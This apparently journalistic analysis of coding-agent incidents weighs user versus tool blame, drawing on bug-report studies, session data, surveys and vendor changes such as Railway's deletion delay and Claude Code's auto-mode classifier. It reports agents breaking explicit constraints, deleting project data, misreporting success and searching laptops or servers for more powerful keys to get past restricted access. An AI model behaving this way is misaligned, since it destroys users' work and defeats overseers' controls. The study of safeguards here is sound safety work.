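| A hard control failed, though the user had understood it correctly | 3 | A Codex user set a filter to hide certain settings from the agent, but a saved snapshot restored them. |
| A control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | A Claude Code user's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. The agent used shell commands instead. |
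| The user relied on a soft instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | A user trusted safety guidance that a move would never become a deletion. When a move failed, Claude Code deleted five project folders. |
| The user didn't know the agent could do something | 5 | The email address a user signed in with ended up in ten saved changes to a project. |

In 16 episodes the user noticed only after damage had occurred. The Claude Code user in the table found out days later, after a corrupted file had reached the backups. Nine people noticed while the agent was acting, and five noticed afterwards but before the action had further effects. Nobody noticed before the action began, but this is partly because of how Yan chose the cases, since a user who refuses a bad command at the prompt has no damage to report.

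Users' attempts to step in didn't always help. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then tried to undo its edits with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any. Users fully contained the problem in six episodes and partly contained it in eight.

### What the bug reports imply about blame

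Critics have little basis for blaming users in the three episodes where a hard control failed, because those users had set the kind of limit that critics recommend. Critics could still ask about the users' backups.

The 17 cases of unclear coverage are harder to judge. The control worked as its makers had built it to, which seems to fit the charge of "user error", but the charge also assumes that a competent person would have known how the control behaved. Yan's reporters were mostly experienced developers. In 12 of the 30 episodes the user had relied on the product's documented behaviour, and in five on a control they had configured. In the path model's terms, these users had tried to do their duty but lacked the capacity to see where the protection ended.

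Blaming the tool fits these cases better, as long as "the tool" means the product and not the model. A more obedient model wouldn't have helped the Claude Code user, because the model never received the safety rules. Someone at the company decided how those rules would load, and the program could have shown the user which actions the rules covered.

Blaming the user is most plausible in the five episodes involving soft instructions, since Anthropic, for example, tells its users that written instructions don't change permissions. The maker is also partly to blame, because the agent still did the damage. These episodes most resemble viral stories such as Replit's code freeze, but they have the weakest evidence because all five rest on the user's account alone. In 18 of the other 25, a reproduction, the source code or a maintainer supports the explanation.

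Besides choosing cases for their detail, Yan coded them alone and was still finding new kinds of technical fault when the reading stopped. Bug trackers are probably also skewed towards blaming the tool, because a developer who knows she turned off the confirmation prompts and kept no backup has little reason to file a bug report, unlike one whose blocking rule failed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which drew on 16,586 GitHub issues, notes that reporters frequently leave out the exact prompts, so readers can't check whether the request was vague.

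Bug reports also record failures too dull to go viral. In three of Yan's episodes, the software blocked something the user had clearly authorised. Codex users who had given the agent full access and turned off approvals still couldn't get it to delete some cache folders, because a hidden policy overrode the visible setting. Failures like this may tempt people to loosen other controls, and commenters would blame them for doing so after an accident.

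### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, published in May 2026, gets closer to ordinary use. Its 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 code repositories and date from September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had either put their chat histories in public repositories or opted into a service that publishes them.

The study looked for pushback, where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model read each session whole, since a complaint may make sense only alongside an earlier instruction, and had to support each suspected breakdown with quotations. A second pass discarded 46% of the suspected breakdowns because the evidence didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

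The researchers call these breakdowns misalignment and sort them into seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can take several forms at once.

| Form | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit rule the developer had set | 38% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported its work, for example by claiming success too early | 23% |
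| Faulty implementation | Wrote code that didn't work | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the project or the cause of a fault | 12% |
| Overreach | Did more than the developer had asked | 10% |
| Execution error | Ran a malformed command or used the wrong path | 3% |

The most common complaint was that agents ignored instructions, which supports the viral stories. But many of the broken rules were minor, such as a request to reuse an existing to-do list. This helps explain why soft instructions account for only five of Yan's 30 episodes. Yan included only failures with real consequences, and classified them by what the user had relied on.

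In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort and lost trust. The developer had to repeat a request, correct the agent or check its claims. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%), about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, as in the viral stories. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work.

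The figure of 11 is uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, the lowest accuracy of any label in the study. If 1% of the damage labelled easy to reverse was actually hard to reverse, the number of serious episodes would more than double.

The method also misses some of the worst cases. A developer who discovers the next morning that a database is gone may never return to the session to complain. Yan's user, who noticed the corrupted file days later, might have left no pushback. Few companies working on private systems are likely to publish their sessions, either. Serious damage could be several times as common as the study suggests and still be a tiny share of what goes wrong.

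The low rate of damage doesn't show that agents are safe when nobody is watching. Few sessions showed how a problem ended, but in 91% of the cases where they did, the agent fixed it after the developer objected. Developers complained less often per message in command-line sessions, where they tend to hand over larger jobs. But damage in those sessions reached systems outside the project in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for agents inside a code editor. These findings support the critics who say that users should watch their agents, although watching protects poorly against a single fast deletion.

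The study's findings on causes seem to support blaming the tool. The model attributed 36% of episodes to an agent failing to follow a clear instruction and 15% to an instruction that left too much open, and could not determine the cause of another 27%. However, the study counted an episode only if the developer complained, and people complain about an agent more readily than about their own prompts.

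### How a rare loss becomes a daily story

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run 10 million agent sessions a day and that one session in a million permanently destroys something. If one in ten of the resulting ten daily losses leads to a post that spreads, readers see a new story every day. Yet a developer who runs ten sessions a day, 250 days a year, has only a 0.25% chance of such a loss each year.

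If agents became ten times safer but people used them ten times as much, stories would appear at the same rate, and a reader who judges the danger by how many stories she can remember wouldn't notice the improvement. The risk still isn't negligible for a company with 400 developers like this one, which should expect about one such loss a year.

Going viral can also distort who seems to be at fault. In another invented example, agents wrongly delete 1,000 databases, and 900 of the owners restore a backup within the hour. Those 900 have little to post about, so nearly all the stories come from the other 100. Readers conclude that people who use agents don't keep backups, although 90% of these owners did. In the famous cases, a missing backup was the factor most clearly linked to blaming the user, but missing backups may be common in those cases partly because they help make a case famous. The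 same effect can make products look less safe than they are, since people rarely post about commands that a sandbox blocked.

Some serious failures never become stories because the people involved keep quiet. The interruption involving Amazon's Kiro became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. We therefore can't tell from the number of viral stories whether the danger is smaller or larger than it looks.

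### The same selection in databases and research

Incident databases depend on news reports, so they favour newsworthy failures, even though they look more systematic than a social media feed. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS rests on three reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study that used this database, warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the press reach it. Collections like this usually reflect how people report failures more than how often failures occur.

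*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that a failure must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it, and the database then has to include that record. The biases at each step multiply. As an invented example, if a dramatic failure had a 90% chance of passing each filter and a dull one had a 50% chance, the database would capture about 66% of the dramatic failures and 6% of the dull ones. The framework lists acute, dramatic and novel harm to a vocal English-speaking victim among the features that make inclusion likely. Crane's post about PocketOS had most of these features.

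Trends in reported incidents are no more reliable than the totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI brings in more reports even if failures haven't increased, while individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says underreporting is probably much the larger effect. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, says the databases also overrepresent cases involving large, English-speaking companies.

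*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 entries and separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. Replit's deletion was actual harm, whereas researchers showed only that a crafted email could extract data from Microsoft's Copilot, and nobody documented an affected customer. The registry also records who acted separately from how the event became public. This makes it easier to see how events came to be included, but events that nobody disclosed are still missing.

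Studies that find incidents through social media don't rely on press coverage, but their samples are still selective. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found their 698 incidents by starting with 3.39 million posts about AI that contained either a term related to scheming or a word expressing a reaction such as shock or fear. Language models filtered these down to 895 credible reports, some of which described the same incident. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand so that each would count only once, but the sample still depends on what people found alarming enough to post. The highest-scoring case was the Matplotlib agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which was already famous.

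The incident study found 65 incidents in the first month, starting in October 2025, and 319 in the last, which ended in March 2026. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about scheming doesn't easily explain the increase. But the study didn't measure how much people used agents. In the session records, which cover a longer period, complaints per message fell. Both findings can be true if agents were improving while people used them far more or gave them riskier jobs. The session study also found that broken constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of complaints.

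A viral story can also turn up later as apparently separate evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a guide for engineers, gives advice on limiting the damage an agent can do and supports it partly with a May 2026 Reddit thread about an agent that wiped a Railway database in nine seconds. The thread is almost certainly about the PocketOS incident. The advice is sound, but Crane's post, the database entry and the Reddit thread should count as one example rather than three.

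To estimate the risk, researchers need to know how often agents run and how often something almost goes wrong. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that someone catches before they take effect, and working with companies that hold private audit data. Aviation already has a confidential system for reporting near misses. The makers of coding agents could probably supply much of this information, since some see both the sessions and the blocked commands.

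### Have the stories changed developers' trust?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its annual developer survey (Stack Overflow, 2026). Antipov dates the responses to between 23 June and 5 August, about two months after the PocketOS deletion. When asked about trust, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions, and 12.3% didn't trust it for most work.

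Stack Overflow adds up every answer that includes some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is misleading because the question changed. Stack Overflow (2025) asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, and reported that 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. A developer who somewhat distrusts AI and checks everything could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026 without changing her mind.

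About 60% of respondents were favourable towards using AI tools in their work in 2025 and 62% in 2026, on a more stable survey question, so a year of stories about deleted databases didn't visibly turn developers against AI. Opinion might have improved more without the stories, but the survey can't show that.

Distrust rose earlier, from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. Viral deletions can't explain this rise, because the 2025 survey closed on 23 June, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), and Replit's agent didn't delete Jason Lemkin's database until July.

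Developers were already wary of agents. In the 2025 survey, 87% had concerns about the accuracy of agents' information, though only 31% used agents at work, and 76% had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, and 67% used it to write code in areas they knew. Most developers seem to keep AI away from the systems where the famous losses happened. But Crane's agent was supposed to be working on a test copy, so some developers may be more exposed than they think.

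Antipov reports that the most common reason for avoiding AI in 2026, chosen by 17.1%, was the fear of losing skills or training a replacement, rather than lost data.

These figures describe only the people who chose to answer. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The survey questions are also about AI output in general, and someone can trust an agent's code but refuse to give it access to a database.

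No published study seems to link a change in developers' trust to a particular incident. An annual survey is poorly suited to finding such a link because so much else changes from year to year. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey might still allow a rough test, because it was open on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stack Overflow plans to release the full data. If the data include response dates, researchers could compare answers from before and after the disclosure, although people who respond late may differ from those who respond early.

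## What changed in products and working rules after the incidents

The viral stories don't seem to have changed many developers' opinions of AI, but several products changed soon after a famous failure. The timing alone is weak evidence that the failure caused the change, since the company may already have planned it. The evidence is stronger if the company names the incident as its reason, and weaker if it had announced the same change earlier.

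### Railway's 48-hour delay

The clearest case is Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion, which Jer Crane's agent made through Railway's API. At the time, the API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions. Railway had added the delay to the API by 28 April 2026, four days after the deletion. Abdelwahab opened Railway's announcement of the change with the PocketOS deletion and wrote that API deletions had been immediate "until this week".

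Railway's delete command now schedules the deletion, and the customer has two days to cancel it. Railway also delayed deleting the backups, which the old command had removed from the customer's view.

Railway had known about the problem since at least 13 April, when another customer lost a live database in the same way, but it did not change the API until Crane's post had reached millions of people. The publicity therefore probably mattered more than the failure itself, although a second loss in two weeks might have persuaded Railway to make the change anyway.

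The delay met only part of what Crane had asked for. He wanted keys that customers could limit to particular operations, but the ordinary keys Abdelwahab lists are limited by account, workspace, project or environment. A key made for adding domains could apparently still delete a volume in the same project. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a key. Crane had also demanded a figure for how quickly Railway can recover data, but Abdelwahab gave none.

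A two-day recovery window isn't always long enough. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the volume is gone. The window is still a better protection than most, because it works regardless of why the agent deleted the volume or who was at fault.

Abdelwahab was less careful in describing Railway's own connection for agents, saying it uses short-lived keys and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". An agent can still delete the wrong thing if any of those tools can delete something.

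Tom's Hardware thought Railway appeared to admit some fault, but had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Crane had blamed both Railway and Cursor, so not every company blamed in public visibly responded.

### Replit's second database

After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025, the company announced a set of changes within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's community for software founders. Until then, each app on Replit had used one database for both testing and live data. Replit gave each app separate test and live databases, and restricted the agent to the test database by default.

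Replit also made it easier to restore an earlier version and gave the agent access to the company's documentation, so that the agent would be less likely to wrongly tell a customer that recovery was impossible. The company was preparing a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Replit had announced the separation of development and production databases before the deletion, although Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* presented it as a response to the backlash. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes a Replit post that introduced "dev/prod separation for databases" along with other security features. The post is almost certainly *Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding*, which has the same length and author in Plushcap's list and is dated 15 May 2025, two months before the deletion. Some customers had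 been setting up a second database by hand since January.

Replit already had the idea for the change before the incident, but the incident probably sped it up and may have made it a default rather than an option. Replit connected the changes to Lemkin's case in a later post, according to Plushcap's summary, but a company has an incentive to present work already under way as a response to its critics.

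By May 2026, Replit automatically created a live database when a user published an app whose test database contained data. Users with an older type of database still had to turn this on themselves.

Replit didn't fix Lemkin's loudest complaint, which was that the agent ignored his code freeze. SaaStr, which says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, doubted that even the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit instead reduced what an agent could reach if it ignored instructions. That's sensible, since a company can guarantee that two databases are separate but not that an agent will follow instructions.

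### Amazon's peer review

After the Kiro interruption in December 2025, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It said it did this "not because the event had a big impact (it didn't)" but because it wanted to learn from experience. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company trained staff, and argues that introducing these safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with calling the interruption user error.

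A company can think an engineer made a mistake and still want a second person to catch the next one.

Amazon gave no date for the new rule but described it as already in place on 20 February 2026, about ten weeks after the interruption and one day after the Financial Times published the story. Outside criticism therefore can't easily explain the change. Amazon reviews its failures internally, and it had suffered this one itself, whereas Railway's customers bore the losses in April.

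Peer review depends on the reviewer paying attention. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 code review comments at Microsoft, of which only 14% concerned defects. Reviewing access requests differs from reviewing code, but a colleague who approves such requests all day may also stop reading them.

Amazon made a similar argument in March 2026, after an outage on its shopping site. The company said its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Fortune). Amazon still blamed the engineers, but it at least admitted that its systems needed fixing too.

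### Agents that ask less often

While Railway and Amazon were making dangerous actions harder, the makers of coding agents were removing approval prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code, in which a separate classifier model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default, which asked before every file edit and command, "purposefully conservative". On 14 August auto mode became the default for individual and team plans, and by late September *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it as the general default.

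OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) records that by the end of August OpenAI had retired a Codex setting that asked users before every change, including changes inside the sandbox. Users who want these prompts now have to write rules for particular commands.

Neither company cited a viral incident as its reason. Both wanted agents to work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reported that business customers using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Both companies also argued that the prompts weren't protecting anyone.

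| Change | When | Company's stated reason | Support for a link to the incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railway's API delays deletions | Within four days of the PocketOS deletion | The PocketOS deletion | Strong |
| Replit separates test and live databases | Announced within 72 hours of Lemkin's loss | Preventing similar losses | Moderate, because Replit had announced it in May |
| Amazon requires peer review | Within about ten weeks of the Kiro interruption | Learning from the interruption | Strong for the interruption, weak for public criticism |
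| Codex offers Auto-review | About the same time as the PocketOS deletion | Too many approval prompts | None |
| Claude Code makes auto mode the default | Sixteen weeks after the PocketOS deletion | Unread prompts and longer unattended work | None |

### Why people stop reading the prompts

When an agent asks permission for dozens of harmless actions, the user gets used to agreeing, and a dangerous request then looks like all the others. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue.

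Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. The high rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading the prompts, because an attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it gets, and inattention is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users may review individual requests less carefully, though a plan also contains much more to disagree with.

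Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because most of the testers approved a planted command that anyone reading it should have refused. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) summarizes a survey of 203 users. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

Users also turn off permission prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For example, a user who tells Claude Code to stop asking about Python has also allowed Python scripts that delete files.

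*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". They build the product, so ignorance is a poor explanation. If people routinely switch off a strict default, a looser one that they keep may protect them better.

### The current defaults

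The defaults changed often during 2026.

| Product | What it does without asking | When it asks or stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code, late November 2026 | Most actions, unless the classifier blocks them | After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or when the user has set a rule to ask |
| Claude Code run by a script, late November 2026 | Actions that need no approval | Refuses the rest unless the user has arranged approval in advance |
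| Codex on the user's computer, June 2026 | Edits and commands inside the project folder, with no network access | Before writing elsewhere or using the network |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud, June 2026 | Work inside an isolated container, offline | The user has to enable internet access for the project |

Anthropic still lets users return to manual approval and lets organisations turn auto mode off. In its guide to permission modes, it also tells users not to use auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, approval requests went to the user by default, and Auto-review was optional. Codex recommended read-only access in folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to reverse.

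According to Farrag and Saber, Claude Code in auto mode needs a person to retry merging an agent's finished work into the main code. This is closer to how GitHub's Copilot agent works than to Cursor's product, which can approve low-risk changes itself.

The name of a mode can still mislead users. Crane said his Cursor agent had been in Plan Mode, which he took to be read-only. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can still run shell commands to explore. If the user has made the bypass option available in that session, neither the classifier nor a prompt stops those commands, and edits aren't blocked either. A user who sees "plan mode on" could reasonably expect more protection than this.

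Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. That helps when the user is away, but Dana's request to "clean up the old database" needed clarifying.

The new default also weakens a common argument for blaming users, that anyone who turned off the prompts had accepted the risk. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he switched to auto mode in June and felt that "if it went wrong that was on me". He saw the August change differently, because a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. When Anthropic chooses that setting for them, it becomes partly responsible for making it safe. A user who then points the agent at a live system, against Anthropic's advice, is still partly responsible for the result.

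### Sandboxes, restricted keys and automated checks

A sandbox reduces approval fatigue by making most prompts unnecessary. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval, but auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Of the seven denied, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in only three.

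Codex's default sandbox requires approval for network access, so it would probably have stopped an agent from sending Railway the delete command on its own. The most serious damage Craig's agent did was to his project's version history, which Codex makes read-only. But an agent can still ruin ordinary files in the folder it's allowed to edit. Many jobs also need the network, so users have to keep making exceptions, which is why Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance.

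Restricted keys work even if the agent's maker has made a mistake, because the service that holds the data enforces them. But they achieve very little if the agent can find a more powerful key, such as an old one left on the same disk. In vanburen's thread about Alexey Grigorev's lost database, nerdsniper described agents that lacked access to a service and looked for another way in. They took a key from the settings on his laptop, or logged in to a server and took one from there, and then wrote their own command.

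Automated checks can assess things that fixed limits can't, such as whether the user wanted a specific deletion. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second one decides whether to block it. The classifier's rules cover searching for stray keys, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

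In the experiment where people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89%. Those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's Auto-review stopped about 90% of comparable synthetic cases. Each company tested its own product, and OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security.

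Even at the worse of Anthropic's two results, the classifier would catch far more dangerous commands than an inattentive user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees 100 prompts each working day and that one in 1,000 is dangerous. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, she approves one about every 12 working days. A classifier that catches 83% lets one through about every 59 working days. A developer who reads every prompt carefully would do better than the classifier, and Anthropic concedes that for her it is arguably a step backwards.

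In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it counted a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history. It might have made the same mistake with Grigorev, who let his agent run a "destroy" command without realising what it covered.

Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged real sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own modes, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

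These protections cover different mistakes, so a careful firm would use more than one. OpenAI, for example, says its employees can't run Codex outside a sandbox, and that it blocks some network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A soft delete is still worth having in case a harmful command gets through.

### What developers tell each other to do

The most common advice after these incidents is to keep a backup that the agent can't reach. Someone who had done this would have lost much less in most of the famous cases. The 3-2-1 backup rule existed long before coding agents, and henryjrobinson (2024) applied it to them in *Vibe Coding Live-Saving Tips and Tricks* by never sharing the backup system's keys with Claude. He dates the newsletter to late 2024, which may be too early, since "vibe coding" only became a common term in 2025.

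Developers disagree more about access. In vanburen's thread, dmix thought it "extremely obvious" that nobody should run agents on anything that touches a live server. 8note preferred to allow it with tests and a review before each change, as many companies already require of their human engineers. cozzyd suggested giving an agent its own user account with no keys, a strict form of least privilege that would rule out many useful jobs.

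Grigorev's remedy was to review everything by hand. mrothroc thought this was an overcorrection, because after enough harmless plans Grigorev would get "verification fatigue" and start approving them out of habit. mrothroc recommended starting with manual review, noticing which changes you always approve, and then writing software that lets those through. Terraform's plans are easy for a program to read, so the software could show Grigorev only the ones that destroy something. This is a simple hard control that, unlike a classifier, doesn't depend on inferring his intent.

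Little evidence suggests that a year of such advice changed what most people do. In September 2026, Craig still had no current backup stored elsewhere. In June, two months after the PocketOS story spread widely, the share of Claude Code users with automatic approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some developers must have improved their backups after these stories, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

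### Open-source rules for AI-written code

Open-source projects have written the user's responsibility into their rules. LLVM, a set of compiler tools that many programming languages depend on, adopted a policy in January 2026 that lets contributors use any tool as long as there is "a human in the loop". Contributors must read everything the model wrote before asking anyone else to read it, and they are "fully accountable for their contributions". The policy also bans agents that act in the project's forums and repositories without a person's approval.

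The Linux kernel's guidance for coding assistants forbids an agent from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A person must add it and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Fedora, a version of Linux, approved a similar rule in October 2025. Gentoo, another version, had banned AI-written contributions altogether in April 2024.

Like the vendors' terms of service, these rules make the user answerable for whatever the model writes. The rules are fairer than the terms, though, because a contributor can take a week to read a patch before submitting it, and a maintainer then reads it too. In the terms of the path model, the contributor has both the duty and the capacity to prevent the harm. A user whose agent deletes a volume in nine seconds doesn't have that time, so it would be a mistake to apply the same rule there without asking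 what the user could have seen.

Open-source maintainers adopted rules on AI contributions mostly because they worried about spending their evenings reviewing code that nobody had read. Deleted databases had little to do with it, and Gentoo's ban is older than any of the viral incidents. Matplotlib's dispute with the agent MJ Rathbun exposed a practical weakness in rules that hold a human accountable for an agent's work, because at first nobody could find that human.

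### Whether blame changes anything

The best evidence that blaming users slows fixes comes from Railway. The company referred the first customer to its documentation and changed nothing, but it fixed the API within days after Crane publicly blamed it. If Crane had accepted his harshest critics' verdict and kept quiet, other customers might have lost data in the same way.

Amazon blamed its engineer and still tightened its own rules, but it was both the vendor and the victim. When customers bear the loss, a vendor has less reason to act if everyone agrees that the customers were careless. So blaming the user is probably most harmful when the vendor does it, and fairly harmless as advice from one developer to another.

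People who blame the user sometimes give good advice, such as keeping backups. Developers can do this without waiting for any company, and backups also protect against faults that have nothing to do with AI. Telling people to read every prompt is much worse advice, because they demonstrably can't keep it up and may be driven to switch the prompts off.

Blaming the tool could make users careless. Someone who expects the vendor to catch every mistake may stop making backups, and auto mode gives people a new reason to pay less attention. But the Claude Code figures suggest that carelessness was already common before auto mode, when users were supposed to check everything themselves. Anthropic says one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers were responding to permission prompts by bypassing the checks entirely. For those engineers, auto mode was safer than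 no checks at all, though Anthropic chose the example and had a product to promote.

To bring about a quick change, a complaint about a tool also has to identify something the company can readily fix. Getting an agent to follow instructions reliably is a hard research problem for its maker, whereas a hosting company whose API destroys data immediately can fix that in a week. Railway's other customers got their 48-hour grace period because Crane's long and rather one-sided post included a complaint about immediate deletion.
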